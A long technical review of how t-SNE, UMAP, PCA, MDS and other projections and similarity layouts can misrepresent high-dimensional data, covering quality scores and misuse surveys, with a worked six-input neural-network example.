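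Bergam and colleagues did this with a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each measured on 50 variables. They shrank the differences between the squared distances and added a constant to every squared distance. The t-SNE plots of the original and altered data were practically indistinguishable, but a heatmap of the distances showed clear blocks for the original data and much fainter ones for the altered data. People often apply PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality. In tests on two artificial clusters, though, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots after PCA.

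The same property means that two datasets can have nearly identical distances and completely different plots. Adding a large enough constant brings any dataset arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, a set of points that are all equally far apart. Every plot that t-SNE can produce for n items is therefore also a possible plot for some dataset that is almost a simplex. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and obtained a range of very different layouts by changing the squared distances by about 1%. This matters in practice because data with many variables often have nearly equal distances between points.

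UMAP has a similar weakness. Its weights depend on dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ, so adding the same number to every unsquared distance leaves the weights unchanged. In the experiments, UMAP produced much the same clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, though in different positions, and it was just as unstable on the near-simplex.

Both methods can be defended because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so every cell in the impostor dataset has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, as in the original. A reader who concludes only that certain cells are more like each other than like the rest is right about both datasets. Insensitivity to an added constant can even be useful, because independent noise in many variables adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which makes all items look almost equally far apart. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from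 two clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the t-SNE plot kept showing two clusters even as the distances became more and more alike, so the plot was a better guide than the raw distances.

The defence works only when the order of neighbours reflects real structure in the data. Pure noise also has an order of neighbours, and t-SNE and UMAP preserve it in the same way. A cluster in the plot is a reason to look for a difference between the items, but its separation does not measure how large that difference is.

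### A single point and a distant outlier

Clusters can also disappear. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added one point at the mean of all the others, and the clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

This happens because, in many dimensions, the middle of the data is closer to every point than the other points are. If n points are all at distance 1 from each other, their mean is at a squared distance of 1/2 − 1/(2n) from each, or a distance of about 0.7. A point added there becomes the nearest neighbour of all the others. With 400 equidistant points, about 55% of each point's neighbour probability goes to the added point at a perplexity of 30, and about 81% at a perplexity of 5, which leaves little to hold the clusters apart.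 Bergam and colleagues prove that at a perplexity of 1, a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and one with no clusters can have identical t-SNE plots once such a point is present.

Such a point would have to be added deliberately, and a single one affected UMAP less. But language-model data are vulnerable to a more modest version of the attack. The researchers took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each described by 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 specially constructed points halved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE plot. They also added 1,100 distant outliers, but the topics stayed intact because t-SNE placed the outliers in the existing clusters.

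That absorption is a problem for anyone looking for outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 in any finished t-SNE plot with many points, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In their tests it seldom exceeded 0.2.

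This happens because an outlier's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, like any other point's, so it always has neighbours and t-SNE pulls it towards them. Van der Maaten and Hinton designed it this way deliberately, because otherwise an outlier would have almost no effect on the cost function and its position would be arbitrary. On a sample of 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, whereas PCA kept most of them separate. UMAP tends to place outliers even deeper inside the clusters.

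### Settings, starting positions and chance

Running t-SNE twice on the same data can produce different plots, because different random starting layouts can lead to different final ones. UMAP varies too, because it randomly samples which pairs of points to push apart. McInnes and colleagues compared the two methods on a million cells by checking how well plots of smaller samples matched the plot of the full data. UMAP with 5% of the cells matched better than t-SNE did with any sample size.

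How much the plot varies depends on the data. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 datasets, using the default settings. To compare two runs, the researchers shifted, rotated and scaled one plot to fit the other and measured the remaining differences. Some datasets gave nearly the same plot every time, but for others the differences were large. In one artificial dataset of circles, even the number of apparent clusters changed between runs.

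A plot that comes out the same every time can still be misleading. The same study ran UMAP on points from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, which form one smooth cloud with no clusters. UMAP drew areas of higher and lower density in it, and the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run. Every run reproduced the random variation in that sample because it was part of the data. McInnes and colleagues had warned in 2018 that UMAP can make such variation look like structure, and compared this to seeing constellations among the stars. They found it most likely with few items, noisy data and a small number of neighbours.

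*Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (Irizarry, 2024) applies UMAP to 100 points drawn from one normal distribution of three correlated variables. UMAP split the points into separate pieces, and repeating the simulation gave a different plot. Each repeat also drew new points, so not all of this variation is due to UMAP. Irizarry also plotted genetic data from Puerto Ricans and African Americans, two populations with mixed European and West African ancestry. UMAP put them mostly in two distinct clusters. In the PCA plot, both were spread between the European and West African groups without a clear boundary, which agrees with the known history.

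One remedy for false stability is to disturb the data before each run. The ensemble study added random noise or left out some items, then took the median position of each point over all runs. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false structure and had little effect on standard quality scores. Larger disturbances made the arrangement of whole clusters more accurate on several measures, but preserved close neighbours less well.

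The study also tried five ways to show the variation. The simplest is a plot of median positions, coloured by how much each point moves. Side-by-side plots of differing runs show whether clusters split or merge, but readers can't follow individual points from one plot to the next. Ellipses around each point show its usual range, and in data on human activities they revealed two stable clusters with a few unstable points between them. Lines trace each point's movement from run to run, and a density map of all runs together shows which clusters persist. The researchers haven't yet tested which of these displays people read correctly.

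A change of settings is harder to interpret than a change of random start, because it may alter what the algorithm is meant to preserve. Changing the perplexity, for example, changes the neighbour probabilities before any point moves. If a cluster then splits, either the neighbourhoods have changed or the algorithm has arranged the same neighbourhoods differently. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations for a variant of t-SNE that starts from a network. The variant raises each item's neighbour probabilities to a power chosen so that they add up to a setting, λ, and then divides them by λ.

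This can reverse the order of an item's neighbours, which few users would expect. For an item with three neighbours at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the differences become sharper if λ is below 1 and flatter if it is between 1 and 3. At 3, the number of neighbours, all the probabilities are equal. Above 3 the order reverses, and λ = 5 gives 0.24, 0.31 and 0.45, so the weakest neighbour becomes the strongest. Since the turning point depends on the number of neighbours, the same λ can flatten the probabilities of one item and reverse the order of another's.

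Wang and colleagues measured the effect of λ on the plot by changing it while keeping the starting positions and everything else fixed. Random starting positions alone moved the points by roughly 17% to 27% of the plot's typical radius, enough to hide an effect of λ or be mistaken for one. Across six networks, some layouts kept changing as λ rose, some changed early and then settled, and some barely moved. The spread in the number of neighbours did not predict which pattern a network would follow. On four networks with known classes, trying four values of λ achieved at least 98.48% of the best score from sixteen, so a basic check can require only a few values.

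### No flat picture can keep every neighbour

Better settings or a better algorithm cannot remove all of these errors. Consider an item with six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. A faithful plot would place all six within some distance r of the item and more than r from each other. This is impossible in the plane, because at least two of the six must form an angle of 60 degrees or less at the item, which puts them at most r apart.

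Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, generalise this packing argument. They treat the data as a network of n items in which each pair are either neighbours or not. A layout preserves the network if neighbours are closer than r and non-neighbours are at least αr apart. With α = 1 the reader can recover every neighbour from the plot, while a smaller α allows some overlap between the two sets of distances. For almost all networks, the number of dimensions needed grows at least with the logarithm of n, even when α is small, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough. In ordinary Euclidean space with α = 1, the requirement rises to about n/15 dimensions, so a typical network of 1,000 items would need at least 66.

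"Almost all" refers to all possible networks, counted equally. In a typical one, each item is a neighbour of about half of the others, unlike in the data people usually plot. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also studied networks in which each item has the same small number of neighbours. The required dimension still grows without limit, but slowly. With ten neighbours each and α = 1, their formula rules out the plane only above about 50 million items. The formula gives only a minimum dimension, so real plots can fail with far fewer items, as the example with six neighbours does with seven. The theorem does not show how many neighbours a particular plot of 10,000 items gets wrong.

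In a random network with built-in groups, the dimension needed to preserve neighbourhoods typically grows with the number of items, even when the groups are pronounced. This is compatible with the guarantee for t-SNE, which concerns whole clusters and not which items are neighbours within them. A plot can therefore separate ten digits almost perfectly and still be wrong about which images of a 7 are most alike. Snoeck and colleagues leave open the largest share of a given dataset's neighbourhoods that a two-dimensional plot could preserve.

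## What a reader may conclude from a projection

A flat projection of many-dimensional data can misrepresent which items are close to each other. It can place items together that are not close in the data, and these false neighbours can make unrelated items look like a group. It can also separate items that are close in the data, and these missing neighbours can break a real group into pieces.

### Scores for neighbours and distances

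The usual scores compare each item's k nearest neighbours in the data with its k nearest in the plot. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σ (r − k)

Here n is the number of items, and the sum runs over every false neighbour of every item. The rank r is the false neighbour's position when all the other items are sorted by their distance from the given item in the original data. The further r is above k, the more that neighbour lowers the score. The fraction scales the result so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible, as long as k is less than half of n. Continuity uses the same formula for missing neighbours, with r as the rank in the plot.

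Stress compares distances instead. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between two items in the data and δᵢⱼ their distance in the plot, then

stress = Σ (dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A stress of 0 is perfect, and there is no upper limit.

Two plots of the six-input example show what makes these scores high or low. One is the PCA plot, and the other has h3 on the horizontal axis and h4 on the vertical. In the second plot, the nearest point to A is F, because they have the same h4 and their h3 differs by only 1. In the data, F is the farthest of the other five points from A, so r = 5. B and E pair up in the same way (r = 4), as do C and D (r = 3). With k = 1, each point adds r − 1, so the sum is 2 × (4 + 3 + 2) = 18. Multiplying by the fraction 2/48 gives 18/24, so the trustworthiness is 1 − 18/24 = 0.25.

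| | PC1 against PC2 | h3 against h4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (k = 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Continuity (k = 1, tied ranks averaged) | 1 | 0.46 |
| Stress | 0.00005 | 0.51 |
| Can a straight line separate "yes" from "no"? | no | yes |

The PCA plot scores better on every measure, but only the other plot shows the network's decision. The scores measure how well a plot preserves neighbourhoods and distances, and h3 has almost no influence on either. A reader should therefore trust the scores here when studying how the inputs group, but ignore them when studying how the network decides.

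Stress also depends on the size of the plot. Doubling every coordinate of the PCA plot raises its stress from nearly 0 to 0.99, although the plot looks the same to the reader. Some versions of stress avoid this by first rescaling the plot to fit the data as well as possible.

### Bad pictures with good scores

In the six-input example, the high-scoring plot at least shows the groups accurately. In *Necessary but not Sufficient*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) deliberately built plots that score well but get the groups wrong too. Starting from an ordinary projection, they trained one neural network to predict each point's score from its position, and a second to place the points where the first predicted high scores. The second network copied the original plot for the first 10 passes through the data and could then move the points freely.

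Many of the results were plainly useless, with points piled on top of each other or pushed into a corner, but their scores barely fell and sometimes rose. One original plot showed handwritten digits projected with Isomap, which measures distances along chains of neighbours. Its trustworthiness score rose from 0.76 to 0.91 as the plot got worse.

A reader would probably reject such a plot on sight, so the researchers added a step that spread the points out as if springs connected nearby points. The new plots looked more plausible, and the scores again changed little, but the plots showed shapes that did not exist in the data, including a dumbbell, a ring and a cloud of apparent outliers.

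The study covered 480 combinations of dataset, projection method, target score and neighbourhood size, and measured 17 scores for each. Some scores were harder to keep high in a bad plot than others. When the researchers targeted the trustworthiness of a t-SNE plot of the digits, trustworthiness fell only from 0.95 to 0.94, but the proportion of points closer to the centre of their own class than to that of any other fell from 0.80 to 0.52. Scores based on distances also tended to fall when the target score was based on neighbours. No single score detected every bad plot. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend using several scores of different kinds.

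The researchers acknowledge that these plots are unlikely to arise by accident, but the result matters because people treat a high score as proof that a plot is accurate. A low score is a good reason not to trust a plot's neighbourhoods, but a high score doesn't show that a particular ring or gap is real. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 133 papers on the reliability of projections, advises matching the score to the task, for example by using a score designed for clusters when the reader is looking for clusters.

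### Why an expected cluster is missing

None of these scores explains why a plot lacks a cluster that its maker expected. The data may not contain it, the settings may have hidden it, or the algorithm may have drawn it badly. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates these causes by checking the weighted network of neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any points.

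Precision and recall need a label for each item, such as its class. Precision is the share of an item's total edge weight that goes to items with the same label. Recall is high when items with the same label are well connected. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how strictly recall defines a connection. At 0, an indirect route through other items with the same label is enough, and at 1 only a direct edge counts. If both measures are high but the cluster is missing from the plot, the drawing step caused the loss. If both are low, no drawing that is faithful to the network can show the cluster.

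One test of this used 19,029 nerve fibres from brain scans, in eight classes. One UMAP plot showed a class split in two, with another class in between. Recall showed that the class was in one piece in the network, and a second run with the same settings drew it in one piece. For recordings of six human activities, the plot accurately showed fewer than six clusters. Only one activity was clearly separate in the network, with 97% of its edge weight going to its own class, while the others mixed in a group of two and a group of three.

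In the six-input example, the UMAP weights with k = 3 give an average precision of 0.92 when the labels are the two groups. When the labels are the network's answers, the average precision is 0.38, about what chance would give, because each input shares its answer with two of the other five. The weights therefore give UMAP no basis for drawing inputs with the same answer as a cluster. But h3 still separates the answers perfectly, so low precision does not show that the layer lacks the information.

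van der Hoorn and colleagues also used the two measures to choose a perplexity for t-SNE on the fibre data. They arrived at 606, far above the usual 5 to 50. This may well give a better plot, but the labels helped to choose it, so its agreement with the labels is no longer independent evidence for them.

### Seven reading tasks

How much a distortion matters depends on what the reader wants to learn. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) identified seven tasks for which people use projections. They used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which of the four common methods (t-SNE, UMAP, PCA and multidimensional scaling) suit each task. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) arranges items so that distances in the plot match a table of distances.

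| Task | What the reader does | Methods rated suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Identify neighbours | Finds the items most like a given one | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Identify outliers | Finds items that don't fit a cluster | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Identify clusters | Counts or outlines groups | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Judge distances between points | Estimates how different two items are | PCA, MDS |
| Judge class separation | Estimates how far apart or mixed the coloured classes are | PCA, MDS |
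| Judge distances between clusters | Decides which clusters are most alike | PCA, MDS |
| Judge cluster density | Decides which cluster varies most internally | PCA, MDS |

For the first three tasks, the reader only has to answer yes or no, such as whether two items are neighbours. For the other four, the reader has to estimate an amount, and PCA and MDS preserve amounts better.

Jeon and colleagues checked whether people follow this division by searching the main visualisation journals and conferences for papers since 2008 that use a projection and propose ways of analysing data visually. They found 312 papers and kept 136, of which 75 included t-SNE and 31 included UMAP. Authors mostly chose suitable methods for the three identification tasks, but often used t-SNE and UMAP for the other four as well. They gave no reason for their choice in 44% of the papers. The pattern persisted in papers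 published after well-known guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019).

In this review, "misuse" means that the method doesn't suit the task, though the conclusion may still be right. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS were misuses too. Finding the two groups in the PCA plot of the six-input example would also count as misuse, although that plot shows every nearest neighbour correctly. The reviewers judged by method alone because almost none of the papers reported their settings. The table is a sensible default, but it doesn't replace checking the particular plot.

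Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why the mismatches are common. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Three used UMAP partly because they expected reviewers to question anything less familiar. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated classes or clusters. Such tuning is a more serious problem than the choice of method, because clusters that were tuned to look separate are weak evidence that the data are separate.

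The reviewers also interviewed eight experts on projections. Five blamed the habit on the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP, which is much easier to find and run than software for the alternatives. Two suspected that people prefer pictures with clear clusters. The sample is small, so the interviews are more useful for explaining the habit than for measuring how common it is.

Visualisation researchers may not be typical users of projections. For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined 21,249 publications outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cited the original paper for at least one of 78 projection methods. t-SNE was among the three most cited methods in 18 of 20 fields and PCA in 16, but UMAP only in biology and medicine. The researchers conclude that scientists use simple linear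 methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. Citations may understate PCA's use, because it is so old and familiar that many scientists use it without citing a source.

They also read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that misreadings of the plots were common. Authors often used the same plot first to confirm that it showed what they already knew and then to look for something new. That confirmation supports the new findings less than it seems to, because a UMAP plot can show three known cell types correctly and still split one of them into meaningless pieces.

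### Two meanings of "outlier"

In the table of tasks, the review rates t-SNE as suitable for finding outliers, and better than PCA. This appears to conflict with a proof by Bergam and colleagues that t-SNE cannot show an extreme outlier as extreme. PCA also did better than t-SNE in their test on card fraud.

The review relies here on an experiment by Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, in which 60 people saw plots of eight datasets made with 12 methods. In the relevant task, one point was red and the rest were grey, and participants circled the red point's cluster. The researchers chose a point near the edge of its cluster in the original data. On average, 85.8% of the points people circled belonged to the right class with UMAP and 85.1% with t-SNE, the two best results.

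An outlier in this sense is a borderline case that may or may not belong to a given cluster. Every red point in the experiment belonged to a class, so participants never had to find an item that belonged to none. In the theorem, by contrast, an outlier is a single point far from all the others.

The two results are therefore compatible, but the review's rating is too broad. The experiment supports using t-SNE or UMAP to decide which cluster a doubtful item belongs to, but not to search for fraud, corrupted data or an input unlike anything the model has seen. Measuring the distance from each item to its nearest neighbours in the original data is a more direct way to find such items, and it requires no plot.

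The experiment also gave t-SNE and UMAP favourable conditions. Xia and colleagues chose datasets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one projection. Before the main study, 20 other people who knew the number and size of the classes picked the best settings for each method with adjustable settings. Someone exploring unfamiliar data has to choose settings without that information.

### Do separate colours mean that the model separates the classes?

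Many papers about models plot the activations of a hidden layer with t-SNE or UMAP, colour the points by class, and present the gaps between colours as evidence that the model separates the classes. People commonly judge class separation for this purpose, according to Jeon and colleagues, who recommend PCA or MDS for that task, among others. t-SNE and UMAP show quite well how much the classes mix, but they exaggerate the space between them.

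If a t-SNE plot of a layer separates the colours cleanly, a reader may conclude that inputs close together in the layer mostly have the same class. But the model may have contributed little to this grouping. In the previous section, t-SNE separated the ten handwritten digits almost perfectly using only the raw pixels. Crediting a layer with separating the classes therefore requires at least comparing its plot with a t-SNE plot of the inputs.

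PCA allows a firmer conclusion when a straight line separates the classes in the plot. That line corresponds to a flat boundary in the layer, which separates the same inputs with a gap at least as wide, because PCA never increases distances. Overlap in the plot does not show that the classes overlap in the layer, since they may be separated along a direction that PCA left out, as in the six-input example.

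How to test the claim in the original space depends on what "separates" means. If it means that each class forms a distinct clump, a suitable test is the silhouette score of the classes, calculated from the activations. For the two groups in the six-input example, the score is 0.61. For the "yes" and "no" inputs it is −0.06, so the inputs do not clump by answer.

The usual test of whether later layers could easily tell the classes apart is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a flat boundary between the classes in the activations. Here, the boundary h3 = 0.5 classifies all six inputs correctly. The silhouette score is bad because the "yes" inputs are far from each other, even though they are all on the same side of the boundary. A network can use such a boundary, so a bad silhouette score is no evidence that it confuses the classes.

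A probe's boundary needs testing on new inputs, as does a separation found on a grand tour. There are 64 ways to label six inputs "yes" or "no", and in this layer a flat boundary can separate the two classes in 52 of them, so success on the six inputs alone means little. Another safeguard is to shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled classes look at least as separate as the real ones. *De novo identification of universal cell mechanics gene signatures*, a biology paper, uses this method and calls the result "trustworthiness", which is unrelated to the score of the same name.

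In the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, the model's accuracy on new inputs already shows how well the classes separate, because the output layer draws flat boundaries between them. A plot can also show which classes the model confuses. In earlier layers, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### Scatterplots and trust

A plot may also change how much people trust a model, whether or not the change is justified. In *Seeing is Believing*, Doppalapudi, Rahman and Rosen (2024) tested this online with simple classifiers that predicted liver disease, credit quality or survival after cancer surgery. They paid 120 people and analysed the answers of the 71 who completed every task and passed at least one of two attention checks. The scatterplots showed two input variables, with points coloured by the model's prediction.

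In one task, participants saw the training data and the predictions of two models and chose between them. Some versions also stated an accuracy for each model, either as a percentage or as a word such as "high". The researchers had invented these accuracies, and the two models were about equally good. Participants were much more likely to choose the model with the higher stated accuracy, and whether they saw a percentage or a word made no significant difference.

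In the other task, participants saw one new case in the plot and said whether they agreed with its prediction. The prediction they saw was sometimes the reverse of the model's. They agreed more often when the stated accuracy was higher. In this task, words did inspire more trust than numbers. Doppalapudi and colleagues conclude that the plots often helped people validate their decisions.

The evidence for an effect of stated accuracy is clearer than the evidence for an effect of the plots. People followed a made-up accuracy score even when they could see a plot of the predictions, so a scatterplot is at best a weak defence against a misleading claim about a model. None of these plots was a projection, and it remains untested whether the wide gaps in a t-SNE plot would make people trust a model too much.

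## Similarity layouts: maps of neurons, features and models

A similarity layout arranges items in the plane using a table of how similar or different each pair is, whereas a projection starts from the items' coordinates. Such a table can exist without coordinates. *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (2019) gives the example of road distances between cities, which are enough to draw an approximate map even if the cities' locations are unknown. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because t-SNE and UMAP turn coordinates into pairwise similarities before placing any points, and they also accept a table of distances directly.

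For the six-input example, the straight-line distances over all four activations are:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6.24 | 4.12 | 11.75 | 14.07 | 14.18 |
| B | 6.24 | 0 | 3.46 | 10.34 | 11.36 | 14.07 |
| C | 4.12 | 3.46 | 0 | 8.54 | 10.34 | 11.75 |
| D | 11.75 | 10.34 | 8.54 | 0 | 3.46 | 4.12 |
| E | 14.07 | 11.36 | 10.34 | 3.46 | 0 | 6.24 |
| F | 14.18 | 14.07 | 11.75 | 4.12 | 6.24 | 0 |

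The distances within each group are 3.46, 4.12 and 6.24, and the closest pair across the groups, C and D, is 8.54 apart. Any layout that reflects these distances will show A, B and C in one place and D, E and F in another, but these groups are not the two output classes. Inputs with the same answer are 9.5 apart on average, and inputs with different answers are 8.6 apart, so a reader who assumed nearby inputs had the same answer would be wrong more often than right.

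### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which fits distances on the page to a table of distances, has an exact solution in its oldest version, classical MDS:

1. Square every distance.
2. From each cell, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply the result by −½.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the new table and keep the two with the largest eigenvalues.
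4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue to get the coordinates.

The second step recovers information about positions from distances alone. For A and F, the squared distance is 201, the row and column means are both 98.83 and the overall mean is 79.17, so the new value is −½ × (201 − 98.83 − 98.83 + 79.17) = −41.25. Multiplying A's centred activations (−5, 5, −0.5, 3) by F's (5, −5, 0.5, 3) and adding the products gives the same number.

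This is why classical MDS on straight-line distances produces the same picture as PCA, as Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020) prove in *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap*. For the six inputs, it gives the earlier section's PCA plot, possibly in mirror image. The plot lacks only the loadings, because the distance table contains no units.

Metric MDS minimises the stress instead, moving the points step by step because no exact formula exists. *Generalized Biplots for Multidimensional Scaled Projections* (2017) warns that people often expect metric MDS to match PCA too, but it generally doesn't. Here the difference would be invisible, since the PCA plot already has a stress of 0.00005.

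### Self-organising maps

A self-organising map places items in the cells of a grid. It stretches the definition of a similarity layout, because it needs the items' coordinates, but people use it for the same purpose. Each cell holds a prototype, a list with one number per variable. In the original algorithm, which *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (2020) describes, training takes one item v at a time, finds the cell with the closest prototype, and moves every prototype w towards the item by

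Δw = α · exp(−δ²/T²) · (v − w)

Here δ is the number of grid steps from the winning cell, α is the learning rate and T sets the size of the neighbourhood. With α = 0.5 and T = 1, the winning prototype moves half the way to the item, those one step away move 18% of the way, and those two steps away move 1%. Both α and T shrink during training, so large areas of the grid move together at first and single cells adjust later. After training, each item goes to the cell with the closest prototype.

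Neighbouring cells end up with similar prototypes, but the rule doesn't prevent similar items from landing in distant cells. The even grid also hides gaps. B and C could occupy adjacent cells, and so could C and D, even though C and D are more than twice as far apart in the data.

### Force-directed placement

Force-directed placement draws a network, so the analyst first has to turn the similarity table into edges, usually by connecting every pair whose similarity is above a cut-off. Kobourov (2012) explains the main variants in *Spring Embedders and Force Directed Graph Drawing Algorithms*. In Fruchterman and Reingold's 1991 version, all nodes repel each other with a force of k²/d, and connected nodes also attract each other with a force of d²/k. Here d is the current distance between two nodes, and k is an ideal distance that depends on the area of the page and the number of nodes. The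 two forces between a connected pair balance at d = k. The algorithm starts from random positions and repeatedly moves each node in the direction of the total force on it. A limit called the temperature caps how far a node can move at each step, and it falls over time so that the layout settles.

Connecting all inputs less than 7 apart in the six-input example produces two triangles with no edge between them. Nothing pulls the triangles together, so they drift apart until they reach the page boundary or the algorithm stops, and the size of the gap between them is meaningless. Adding an edge from C to D holds them together, but the algorithm then gives that edge the same target length as the edge from B to C.

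Kamada and Kawai's 1989 version connects every pair of nodes with a spring whose natural length is proportional to the number of edges on the shortest path between them. It minimises the squared differences between drawn and natural lengths, with more weight on short paths, so it is close to metric MDS on path lengths. According to Kobourov, basic force-directed methods give poor results beyond a few hundred nodes, mainly because they get stuck in arrangements that no small move can improve. Later methods can handle tens of thousands of nodes by drawing a simplified network first and then adding the detail.

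### A map of the four hidden units

The items on a map can also be the units. A common measure of similarity between two units is their correlation r, the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| h2 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With 1 − r as the distance, h1 and h2 are 2 apart, the largest distance possible. With 1 − |r|, they are 0 apart, so the map places them at the same point. The signed version is suited to finding units that are high on the same inputs, and the absolute version to finding units that carry the same information. A map of units is hard to interpret unless its caption gives the distance used.

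No drawing can show all the signed distances correctly, even in many dimensions. Since h4 is 1 from both h1 and h2, which are 2 apart, it has to be at their midpoint. The distances from h3 to h1 and h2 are 0.67 and 1.33, which add up to 2, so h3 has to be on the line between them, 0.33 from the midpoint. But in the table, h3 and h4 are 1 apart, so any layout has to distort at least one distance. The absolute distances fit the plane exactly, as a triangle with h1 and h2 at the same corner.

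Correlation doesn't depend on a unit's range, so h3 counts as much as h1 here, unlike in the distances between inputs. But neither layout shows that h3 determines the output. Adding the output as a fifth item (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") would help, because it correlates perfectly with h3 and would appear at the same point. However, a copy of h3 that had no effect on the output would also appear there, because the layout shows only correlation.

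### Topographic activation maps

Neuroscientists often draw brain activity as a coloured map of the head, seen from above. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) does the same for artificial neurons, which have no natural positions. Krug and Stober (2019) had earlier tried arranging the neurons during training, in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*. They placed a speech recogniser's filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) on a grid and encouraged neighbouring filters to be similar, but a single speech sound could still activate many separate regions.

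The 2022 method works on already trained networks. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the images of each digit and subtracted its average over all ten digits. This gave ten numbers per neuron, and they placed neurons with similar numbers close together. They drew one map per digit, keeping each neuron in the same place, and used red for activity above the neuron's average, blue for below and white for no difference. They filled the space between neurons with interpolated colour.

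They compared 11 layouts of a layer with 128 neurons. Five were a self-organising map, a force-directed drawing of the most similar 7.5% of neuron pairs, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. A sixth used particle swarm optimisation to pull similar neurons together while spacing all of them evenly. The other five each started from one of the first five and used the swarm only to even out the spacing.

The researchers first scored the maps by eye, looking for round maps without holes, with continuous regions of similar activity. The self-organising map split neurons with similar activity into several regions. In the t-SNE map, gaps between neurons made the red region look larger than the number of active neurons justified. The researchers therefore kept only the swarm methods and ran each 100 times. They then scored the maps on how little they changed when blurred or reduced in resolution, and on how few and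 how large their red and blue patches were. UMAP followed by the swarm did best overall on both this network and a convolutional one.

All of these scores improve as the picture gets smoother, but none measures whether the nearest neurons on the map are the most similar ones, as trustworthiness would. The even spacing also removes any gaps between groups of neurons, so the map can't show whether such groups exist.

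The colours can also mislead. If the groups in the six-input example are the "yes" and "no" inputs, h1 averages 6.33 for "yes" and 3.67 for "no". These averages are 1.33 above and below their midpoint, compared with only 0.5 for h3. The colour of h1 would therefore be more than twice as strong, although only h3 affects the answer. The h1 averages differ because two of the three "yes" inputs happen to be among those with high h1.

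Krug and colleagues tested their maps by mislabelling data on purpose. When they relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in a set of test images as trousers, the map for misclassified "trousers" closely resembled the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which pointed to the error. In a second test, they mislabelled 90% of the zeros in a set of training digits, and the maps for correctly and wrongly classified zeros were nearly identical. But this pattern is ambiguous, because it also appeared for sneakers and ankle boots, which were correctly labelled but which the network could not tell apart.

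They also mapped how the image classifier VGG16 responded to photos of faces from seven racial categories. The maps for the categories were easier to tell apart than those for random groups of photos. The researchers treat this as a reason to test applications built on the network for bias, not as proof of bias. They did not test the maps with readers and acknowledge that getting useful insight from them takes practice.

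### Maps of a language model's features

Newer maps show features instead of neurons. Researchers usually find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. One layer can yield tens of thousands of features. Each has a direction, a record of the texts that activate it, and usually a short description written by another language model from some of those texts. A map can base similarity on any of these, and the choice largely determines how the map looks.

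*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on single-cell data, applied UMAP to the features' directions and got a cloud with no structure. Almost all of the directions were nearly at right angles to each other, with a mean cosine of 0.0007 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The study instead used a force-directed layout with edges between features that are active together.

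*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) places features close together when their descriptions have similar meanings, whether or not the same texts activate them. It converts the description of each of 16,384 features in a layer of Google's open model Gemma 2 into a list of 3,072 numbers, then uses UMAP to lay out the features on a map. When a user types in a concept, the system suggests the layers with the most matching descriptions. On the chosen layer's map, a red pin marks the query, matching features are highlighted in blue, and clusters are labelled with keywords that become more specific as the user zooms in.

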